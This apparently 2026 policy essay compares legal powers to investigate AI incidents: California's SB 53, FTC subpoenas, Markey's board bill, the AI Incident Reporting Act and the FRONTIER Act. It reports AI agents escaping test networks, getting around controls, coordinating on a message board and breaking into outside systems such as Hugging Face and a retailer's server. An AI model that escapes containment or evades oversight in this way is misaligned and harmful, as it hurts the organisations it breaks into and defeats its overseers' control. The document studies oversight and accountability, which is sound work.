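California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and applies its strictest requirements only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

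The report can be very short. SB 53 requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The last requirement shows that California's legislators had internal use in mind, so the law avoids some of the EU's difficulty over research.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. It covers:

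- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

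None of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have injured anyone, and none came close to $1 billion in reported damage, so deception is the remaining possible ground for requiring a report under SB 53. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's agents got around controls and exchanged notes on their message board, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report of the incident that started the debate.

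Large developers that fail to report a qualifying incident face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The maximum EU fine for the developer with a turnover of €20 billion is several hundred times larger. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services subpoena records or visit the company, but the office can pass the reports it receives to other authorities. It must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

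New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has played no part in the response to this year's incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December 2025, presented it as building on California's law. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The act sets up an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

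An older state power is more useful for obtaining evidence. California law lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue investigative subpoenas on matters within their jurisdiction and ask a state court to enforce them. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face incident, and served a subpoena in early October. The subpoena demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

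Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. He did not name a statute in the statement Duball quotes, but he said the purpose of the subpoena was to determine whether OpenAI should be held legally accountable.

### The FTC and the Super Intelligence Force

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that an FTC spokesperson later confirmed the demands to CBS News and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The agency also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, which could give it evidence that doesn't come from the developers.

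The FTC's authority rests on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. These definitions help explain why the FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy documents as well as records of security incidents. A company that advertised careful testing and then ran poorly secured test networks might have deceived its customers, regardless of who owned the servers its agents attacked.

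A company has up to 20 days to petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court, like other US agencies. Unlike the European Commission under the AI Act, the FTC can ask executives to testify under oath, but it can't fine them for refusing.

The White House has told companies to report incidents, but there is little sign that they have a legal duty to do so. In October, President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix the problems. Curi reported that the task force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

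"Mandate" may overstate the task force's power, because a task force normally needs authority from a statute, or from a contract the company has signed, to create a legal duty for a private company. Congress has not passed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would create such a duty. Duball noted that the administration's wider safety framework, under which OpenAI and others promised more internal oversight and independent audits, is also nonbinding.

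Companies may comply anyway, because FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the task force, and his agency has just subpoenaed them or could do so soon. That puts real pressure on them, but the mandate does not define an incident, set a deadline or impose a penalty, as a law could. A company can therefore decide for itself which events to report, and it is hard to prove that it left one out.

### The United Kingdom

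The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government teams for testing frontier models, but the government gave it no statutory powers, so its access depends on agreements with developers. It could study Claude Mythos 5's attack closely because it had run the test in which the attack happened. It would have no statutory right to the records of a test at OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill for an AI authority in March 2025, without government backing.

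General laws cover some AI incidents. If an incident involves personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office can demand information from a company that falls under UK data protection law and inspect its premises and equipment. Refusal can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 the office investigated Snap's My AI chatbot, and it closed the case the next year after Snap carried out a fuller assessment of the risks. These powers would suit a case like the retailer's, where the agent copied customer records, but would be of little use if the agent had taken only server settings.

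### Who can ask why when nobody broke a law?

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the Supreme Court said a US agency can investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." But once the agency is satisfied that nobody broke a law it enforces, it has little reason to keep investigating.

Suppose that in the retailer's case the open connection was an honest mistake, the developer had promised its customers nothing about test networks, and no rule required anyone to read alerts within nine days. The authorities' powers would be roughly as follows.

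| Authority | If it suspects a violation | If it only wants to know why the break-in happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand documents and, if those fall short, access to the model | Can evaluate a model for systemic risk, but perhaps not an unreleased one |
| FTC | Can demand documents, written answers and testimony | Can order a written report on the company's practices |
| California attorney general | Can subpoena evidence | Has little basis unless the matter falls within the office's jurisdiction |
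| California's Office of Emergency Services | Can refer a report to other authorities | Can read the developer's report, if the event qualifies for one |
| Super Intelligence Force | Can tell companies to report | Can ask, with no clear legal means to compel an answer |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Can demand information and inspect premises if the incident involves personal data | Has no general power to investigate AI incidents |
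| Legislatures with subpoena power | Can demand documents and testimony for a legislative purpose | Can do the same |

The Commission comes closest to having the power of an accident investigator. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without alleging any violation. Its scientific panel of independent experts can also ask it to request information the panel needs for its own work. But an evaluation mainly covers the model, and many of the causes of an incident lie elsewhere. Running the agent again would not show who opened the network connection or why nobody read the alert. The definition that excludes research models also limits this power.

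Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, an underused power, lets the FTC order companies to file reports about their business and practices without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC used it in September 2025 to question OpenAI, Meta and five other companies about companion chatbots. In principle, it could order a developer to explain how an agent escaped, but these studies can be very slow. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. Because Section 6(b) provides for written reports, it would not let investigators run the model themselves.

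Legislatures have the most freedom to ask why an incident happened. A congressional committee considering a new law can subpoena a company that has obeyed every existing one. But a committee usually has only a few hours with a witness and few staff who could interpret 50 petabytes of logs, and its members may give the next election more attention than technical details such as a network setting.

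The Commission, the FTC and Congress can also each decline to investigate an incident, and if they do investigate, none of them has to publish an explanation of what caused it. Although all three have some power to ask what happened, the retailer might never get an official account of why 4,000 customer records left its server.

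## The case for an independent board that investigates without assigning blame

Supporters of an independent board start from the retailer's problem, that nobody in government has the job of finding out why an AI system broke in somewhere and publishing the answer. Transport already has such a body. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out the cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't write the aviation rules or punish anyone who broke them. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants something similar for AI, and introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026, the day Albanese told Australians about the Medicare breach.

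### Incentives, violations and shared lessons

Markey's main argument is about incentives. In the statement Johnson quoted, Markey said that "the public is learning critical details piecemeal" and that "we cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". A company can fail to disclose details without anybody lying, because its lawyers read a draft incident report with future lawsuits in mind and remove material. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face left out weeks of warning signs.

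Even a well-meaning company would tend to publish too little. Suppose a full account of a failed test network would cost the developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost business, but save each of four rivals $15 million by letting them fix the same fault. Publishing it would leave the industry $30 million better off overall, but the developer is the only company able to publish it and would lose money by doing so. A board that can compel the account takes the decision to disclose it away from the developer.

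Supporters also argue that prosecutors and enforcement agencies ask the wrong questions for this purpose because they look for violations. After the alert of 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run continue. A lawyer building a case would ask whether that advice breached a duty. An accident investigator would ask what the staff could see on their screens, whether anyone had told them about the agents' message board, and whether they had the authority to stop a run. The answers could lead to a useful fix even if everyone on call behaved reasonably. Enforcement cases also often end in a settlement, which leaves the agency little reason to publish an account of the event.

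The final argument is that a whole industry can learn from one honest account. Each of the four developers that acknowledged break-ins investigated mainly its own. A board with all four sets of logs could check whether the cases had a common cause, such as training that rewards agents for persisting when they meet obstacles. There is some evidence that such learning works, since Anthropic found similar break-ins in its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. But no board was involved, so this also supports the view that publicity is enough. Markey's supporters would answer that OpenAI published after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and that nobody should rely on victims being so alert.

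Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. The harms so far had been limited, but the article quoted a warning that "luck is no substitute for the law".

### The Markey bill, clause by clause

The president would appoint the board's five members, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same political party. The NTSB has the same board size, term length and party limit. A five-year term can outlast the president who made the appointment, but that protects members only if the president can't dismiss them early. The party limit makes it harder for one party to write a report alone, though three members would still be a majority.

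The board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, but it would need some distance from the Commerce Department because the department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers on testing their models. Markey also wants the board to examine gaps in federal oversight, some of which could be in Commerce.

The board could subpoena witnesses, so investigators could question the staff who handled the 27 June alert instead of relying on the company's summary. To check Anthropic's account of why its models broke in, investigators would also need the transcripts and probably the model version that ran, so the board's legal powers would have to cover records and model access.

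If a developer refused to comply with a subpoena and the board had to ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court, the administration could quietly end the inquiry by doing nothing.

The board could examine near misses, in which an unauthorised hack by an agent was "narrowly averted". It can learn from these cases without anyone having been hurt, and there may be no victim preparing a lawsuit. Near misses are also the incidents outsiders are least likely to hear about. If a monitor stops an agent one step before it reaches a power company's network, the company's logs may contain no trace of the attempt. A subpoena is useful only once the board knows whom to ask, so the near-miss clause would work much better alongside a duty to report, such as the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

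**Technical staff.** The bill calls for engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. They could reconstruct the route an agent took through a network. To explain why the agent took that route, the board would also need people who train and test models.

The board would work separately from regulators and enforcement agencies, "without assigning legal fault or liability". Those words limit only what the board itself may conclude. Preventing the FTC or a private plaintiff from seeking the same engineer's testimony and using it in court would also require a use restriction.

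### Which incidents would the board miss?

According to Johnson, the bill is meant to let the government investigate cases in which AI models escape their test environments and reach live systems on the internet. But the board's reviews would cover hacks led by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, which is a much smaller group. Federal law generally reserves "critical infrastructure" for systems so vital that losing them would do severe damage to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. If the board used that definition, the incidents of 2026 would probably divide like this:

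| Incident | What the agents reached | Could the board investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A private company's servers | Arguable, most easily as a weakness in the AI supply chain |
| Services Australia and the other Australian bodies | Foreign government systems | Probably not |
| German programming wiki | A public website | Probably not |
| Anthropic's malicious package | A public software repository | Possibly, as a supply-chain weakness |
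| The UK AI Security Institute's test | A real software project | Probably not, unless important systems rely on the project |
| Meta's and Google's cases | Private companies' systems | Depends on what the companies do |
| OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations | A mixture, including governments and universities | Only the cases that reached US federal systems or critical infrastructure |

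Only the supply-chain clause could bring the Hugging Face case within the bill's scope. It would let the board investigate "systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain", and vulnerabilities in a site from which developers worldwide download models could well qualify. But OpenAI could argue that one intrusion isn't systemic, and a court might have to decide this before anyone testified.

Neither clause would clearly cover the break-in at the furniture retailer. The retailer's server isn't critical infrastructure on any ordinary reading, so the completed break-in is out of scope. It also isn't obviously a near miss, because nobody averted it. The board might therefore be able to investigate an agent that almost entered a federal system but not one that copied 4,000 customer records from a shop, even if the same open connection caused both incidents.

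This happens because the board's jurisdiction under the bill depends on who the victim is, while the causes mostly lie with the developer. An agent that leaves a badly sealed network may reach a wiki or a water company largely by chance. A better test would be whether a frontier developer's model escaped its operators' control, whoever owned the system it reached. That test would cover nearly every case in the table, although the board would still need foreign governments' help to obtain evidence held abroad.

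The bill also leaves out AI harms that aren't hacks. The board would not investigate a case in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, or a model gave someone real help with a biological weapon. It is less clear whether the bill covers hacks in which a person uses AI as a tool. The headline of Markey's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to hacks "assisted by" artificial intelligence, which could include a criminal asking a model to write malicious code. Johnson described reviews of hacks led by AI agents, which suggests a narrower scope.

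### The bipartisan bill of November 2026

On 18 November, DiMolfetta reported on a second proposal, a bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, introduced amid a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology providers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. The setting differs from that of Markey's proposal. Outages can have ordinary causes, such as a faulty software update, so a board that reviews them might spend much of its time on events in which no model misbehaved.

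Support from both parties should give this bill better prospects than Markey's, which Johnson called a Democratic bill. Whether it would help investigators as much depends on the powers it gives the board, which can't be inferred from the name "review board." The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up to study major hacks, had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. A new board with the same limits could publish valuable reports about companies that cooperate. To investigate a company that refuses, the board would need the power to demand both documents and testimony and to enforce those demands in court.

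### Ten years of similar proposals

In 2016, well before AI agents could break into computer systems, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Among other tasks, the board would have reviewed past failures to learn from them. Shneiderman was thinking about faulty and biased algorithms in general.

The United States has already set up an NTSB-style board for cybersecurity. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* described an executive order calling for boards modelled on the NTSB to respond to significant breaches, and noted that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had advocated such panels. The order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board. In January 2024 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing titled *The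 Cyber Safety Review Board: Expectations, Outcomes, and Enduring Questions*.

Work on AI incidents in the next few years concentrated on reporting. The best-known American design is Dixon and Frase's 2024 hybrid proposal, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports because each can catch incidents the others miss, as the incidents of 2026 illustrate. Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, so only a mandatory reporting rule could have forced it to disclose the breach sooner. Outside researchers found the German wiki, the kind of discovery that citizen reports are meant to cover. If no rule covers a near miss, an authority might learn of it only if a company reports it voluntarily.

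Dixon and Frase also favoured a federated system, in which different agencies would collect reports in a standard form so that incidents in hospitals could be compared with those in banks. That would help an authority notice patterns, but the hybrid requires only the company's own report. Under a filing duty, a regulator would also have received OpenAI's mistaken statement about credentials at Services Australia, perhaps earlier.

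The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in June 2024 that the UK needed an AI incident reporting system and that the government should build up the capacity to investigate. Wei and Heim's 2025 study also dealt with the design of reporting systems. Ezell and colleagues went further that year by setting out the logs and model access that investigators would need, though their list does not give investigators the power to demand this evidence.

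The break-ins of 2026 changed what legislators asked for. Days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (covered by Nextgov/FCW). The act would mainly require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, but its duties to report incidents and preserve forensic records would also help any later investigator. Markey's bill added subpoena power.

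### Where supporters disagree

Markey would create a new body, while the bill text that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published in July would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside an existing institute within 90 days of enactment. The secretary of commerce, the director of CISA and the head of the federal standards institute would each choose some of its members. The board's stated purpose, to address AI risks, is broader than explaining particular incidents.

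Warner's approach is faster. Five Senate confirmations could take most of a year, and a new agency then has to find an office, hire forensic staff and get them security clearances. But members chosen by the heads of agencies would find it hard to report that one of those agencies ignored a warning. That is tolerable in an advisory board but a serious flaw in one that investigates incidents in which the government itself may have failed. The slow handling of OpenAI's email in Canberra suggests that such incidents won't be rare.

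Another disagreement is about the role of states. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined the day after DiMolfetta's report, would set federal rules for frontier developers, including incident reporting and civil penalties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and the Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, welcomed the room it leaves for Utah and other states.

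A floor makes sense for safety rules, because a company can meet the stricter of two standards, but it fits investigations less well. If a federal board promises an engineer that it won't assign blame while California's attorney general is questioning the same engineer about legal liability, the promise gives the engineer little protection. Both investigations would also need the same logs and the same few people who understand them. But California has already served a subpoena while Congress is still considering bills, so supporters who insist on a national board may wait a long time. State investigations are probably worth having in the meantime, as long as a later federal law specifies who goes first.

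Supporters also disagree about which harms the board should cover. Dixon and Frase's reporting system would cover AI incidents generally. Markey's bill focuses on cyberattacks against important targets, and others would reserve a board for catastrophes and near-catastrophes. A narrow remit lets a small staff do careful work. But OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, and it would have been hard to tell from a first notice which of those cases investigators could learn the most from.

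The board should probably have the authority to investigate a wide range of incidents but a duty to investigate only a few. It could then investigate a minor break-in that revealed a new kind of failure and skip fifty cases of spam from AI agents. But the board might choose incidents for their publicity, or avoid ones that would embarrass a powerful company. It would help to require the board to publish its criteria for choosing cases and to explain why whenever it refuses a victim's request for an investigation.

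### Would a board that can't order changes be toothless?

Critics of the NTSB model have a strong recent example. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB investigated and made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board judged the responses to 11 of them unacceptable. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the system could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

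"How many more decades have to go by", Homendy asked. The board had the evidence, a cause and a remedy, but it couldn't make the regulator act.

Supporters reply that the board has other ways to get results. It can take its findings to the legislature. Eighteen months after the crash, it was pressing Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The board also published its findings, so the public knows about the 59 seconds and which recommendations the FAA resisted. An official who turns down a recommendation has to do so on the record. The NTSB did not class the other 22 responses as unacceptable, although the FAA may not have carried out all 22 recommendations.

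Supporters also see an advantage in the board having no power to write rules, because a body that writes rules has a reason to conclude that they were adequate. The board would be freer to find that a weak regulation contributed to an incident, and Markey's bill would explicitly let it look for gaps in regulation.

This reply works less well for AI than for aviation. The NTSB addresses many of its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. The United States has no such regulator for frontier developers. An AI board could address the companies, which might decline, or Congress, which might not act for years. A company will often fix an open connection without an order as soon as it hears about the danger. Expensive recommendations, such as delaying a product until its test network is secure, are the most likely to stall.

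Congress could strengthen the board at little expense by requiring frontier developers to answer its recommendations. Federal law gives the secretary of transportation 90 days to reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation and to give reasons for refusing any part of it. Developers could face the same requirement, with their replies made public. A developer could still refuse to change anything, but customers, insurers and courts would be able to read its reasons after the next incident. Forcing a company to make changes it disagrees with would require the power to give orders, and many supporters of a board would accept a regulator with that power alongside it.

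## The case for giving these powers to the regulator itself

Supporters of a regulator would put the investigators inside the agency that gives the orders. Suppose an investigation traces the open connection in the retailer's case to a faulty set-up script, and three other developers use the same script. A board could only recommend that all four companies close the connection, just as the NTSB could only recommend changes after the collision near Washington. A regulator could order the companies to close it by Friday, send someone to check, and fine any company that hadn't.

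### Orders, emergencies and scarce staff

Many of the groups that want binding rules for AI have said little about investigations. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory independent audits, but not for subpoenas or incident investigators. But an agency can't enforce a standard for long without a way to find out whether a company met it.

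Alejandro Ortega's *Proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (March 2025) borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. A developer would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and notify a government agency of any later incident. The agency would then take part in changing the developer's safety and security procedures, whereas an investigation board could only recommend changes. But incident reporting would start at deployment, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, some involving models that nobody planned to release.

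Speed matters most while the agents are still running. If an official with the power to suspend a test had heard about OpenAI's 5 July outage that day and understood it, they would have had six days to act before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A board investigator would have had to find an agency with that power, hand over the evidence and persuade its lawyers. Understanding the outage might have been the main difficulty, though, since OpenAI's own leaders didn't grasp what the agents' message board meant.

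People who can do this work are also scarce, as the small safety staff of the EU's AI Office suggests. Suppose the US government could hire 60 people able to read an agent's transcripts and work out what went wrong. If it split them between a board and a regulator, both teams would want the same logs and an interview with the same engineer. In a single agency, the person who worked out how an agent escaped in March could help write the containment rule in June. The risk is that writing rules would displace investigations, because Congress usually sets deadlines for regulations but rarely for investigations.

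*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner already stationed at the developer might have known about the unread alert before the retailer noticed anything, and would at least have known which logs to ask for.

Supporters of giving the regulator these powers accept that it may be slow to fault its own rules, because they think a finding that nobody has to act on is worse.

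### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill gives a government department the most explicit power to demand evidence of any bill now before Congress. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is dated 23 June, four days after the Medicare breach and 18 days before the Hugging Face breach, so Moran wrote it without knowing about either. According to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the bill is H.R. 9477, and its first two cosponsors, both Democrats, signed on in late August.

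The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It sets no threshold of computing power or revenue. Only designated developers would have to report, and only about designated models. The Secretary's rule would determine whether the bill covered a research prototype.

A developer would have seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these has occurred:

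- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at it, or signs that the model is trying to copy its weights out
- capabilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
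- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer sees serious implications for security or public safety
- a near miss involving any of these
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation.

The duty to report evasive behaviour or unauthorised access applies even when no harm results, so it is far wider than California's. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. If Moran's bill had been in force and covered those models, OpenAI would probably have owed the Secretary a report in early June, before the breaches at both Services Australia and Hugging Face. No other provision in the current bills would have given the government a warning that early, although the company would still have had to recognise the significance of what its team had seen.

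A developer need not report evasive behaviour that it drew out solely through an evaluation designed to produce it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would behave in production. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers the Hugging Face incident, because ExploitGym is a test of hacking. But the word "solely" makes that argument hard to sustain, because OpenAI designed the exercise to draw out attacks on practice problems, and the agents attacked a real company.

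The near-miss clause covers only serious events that failed to happen solely because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's actions or luck. If the developer's own monitor stops an agent at the edge of a power company's network, the safeguard worked and the clause doesn't apply. The developer would still have to report the attempt, because the clause on unauthorised access also covers attempts. The near-miss clause therefore matters mainly in other cases, such as when a user came close to getting real help with a weapon but lost interest.

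A duty this broad could overwhelm the department, because agents try to get around obstacles fairly often. The bill directs the Secretary to avoid undue burden and needless ambiguity, so the regulations would have to separate serious attempts from trivial ones.

### How far the subpoenas reach into causes

Under the bill, the Secretary could inspect records, take testimony under oath, subpoena people and documents, and investigate inside the United States and, where the law allows, abroad. After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could impose a penalty of up to $2,000,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that failed to report for 30 days after its deadline could owe up to $60 million. To force compliance with a subpoena or collect an unpaid penalty, the Secretary would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

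All these powers exist to enforce the reporting duty. The Secretary can subpoena only what is "relevant or material to determine compliance with, or violations of" the bill's requirements. On a quick reading, this limits investigators to checking whether developers filed their reports on time.

It probably reaches much further. Each report must include any known or suspected weakness, failed safeguard or "other relevant causal or contextual information". So a developer breaks the reporting rule if it knows why its agent escaped and leaves the reason out, and the Secretary can demand evidence to find out whether that happened. In the retailer's case, investigators could ask for internal messages about the open connection, the record of who opened the alert, and the company's review of the failure. They could also question the engineer under oath. Courts tend to read "relevant" broadly when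 an agency seeks documents.

But the bill requires a developer to report only what it knows when it files. The developer doesn't have to find the cause, so a company that closes the connection and looks no further may have nothing more to report. The Secretary could require reports to include more, perhaps a root-cause analysis, but developers would still have to report only what they knew. The bill also doesn't mention running the model. Investigators could read the transcript of the break-in, but they would have weak grounds for demanding a repeat of it with clearer instructions to see whether the agent behaved differently. Once they were satisfied that the report was complete, they would have no further reason to ask questions, even if nobody yet knew why the agent had attacked.

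The bill also restricts how the answers can be used. Nobody could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" that developer. The information would be exempt from public records laws, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish findings.

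This fits oddly with the argument for a regulator. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Moran said the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly". An exception in the bill would let the Secretary act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but it only lifts a restriction and grants no new power. The Secretary could order a developer to hand over records it had left out, but would need authority from another law to order it to seal its test network. A containment rule for the whole industry might also count as regulating the company whose report prompted it, unless a court accepted that the rule prevented a risk to public safety.

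The protection has gaps. It covers cases against the developer, so it wouldn't clearly stop a prosecutor from using the report against the engineer who left the connection open. It also wouldn't protect the original logs from other investigators. The FTC could still demand them under its own powers, and a court could hold the developer liable on evidence obtained independently of the report.

### The FRONTIER Act

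The main rival bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, has nearly the opposite design. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role at Hugging Face. The bill's lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Its definition of such an incident resembles California's but does not require that a loss of control cause death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would very likely qualify.

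After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The developer would hire a government-licensed private auditor to carry out the assessment, and would have to give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor could therefore see much of what an incident investigator needs. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could then ask for the full report and the material behind it.

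The bill contains no subpoena power. Officials would get most of their evidence through the auditor, who judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate. An auditor could conclude that monitoring was too weak without establishing who ignored the alert in the retailer's case, or why. A developer that shuts out the auditor could owe up to $1 million a day, but this penalty does not cover a breach of the duty to give officials the unredacted material. If a developer refused to hand it over, the Attorney General would have to seek an injunction.

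The bill is strongest in emergencies. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed by the Secretary. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. In September, Trahan called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", MLex reported. The bill would make these orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

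The Secretary probably could not have used them in July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk by the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as California's law. Someone who knew on 5 July only that an intruder had got into an internal service would have struggled to show a risk on that scale. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would also have to prove that adequate evidence supported the order, without being able to subpoena that evidence.

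Moran's bill grants the power to issue subpoenas but not to order fixes, and the FRONTIER Act does the reverse. An agency with both powers would come much closer to what supporters of a regulator have in mind, but neither text creates one.

Neither text does much about the shortage of staff, either. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary. That official would have 180 days to write minimum rules for developers' safety frameworks, a licensing system for auditors and criteria for judging changes to models. The only fees in the bill pay for a register of developers. An office with that workload and no dedicated money would probably leave investigations until last.

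Other supporters were more enthusiastic. Nat Purser of AVERI called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident and pressed for a committee vote in September.

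Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. The exact wording will matter a good deal for investigators. In Moran's bill, for example, one phrase about compliance is the difference between a power to check reports and a general power to investigate.

### Records, boards and an outline

The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve forensic records would fill a gap in both Moran's reporting bill and the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill lets an official demand logs but doesn't stop the developer from deleting them on its usual schedule before anyone asks. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, which helps only if an auditor collected the relevant logs before they were deleted. Congress should pass the preservation duty with whichever bill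 it chooses.

The Risk Board proposed by Senator Mark Warner in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would advise a regulator but would not investigate incidents. The National Security Agency and the Treasury would choose some of its members. The board would recommend good practice and work out how to recognise dangerous capabilities. The federal standards institute, NIST, would run a public database of incidents that companies, researchers and others chose to report. NIST's director would have to identify causal factors in the AI system, its deployment and its operation for each reported incident, but the bill provides no means of compelling the evidence. The director would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident.

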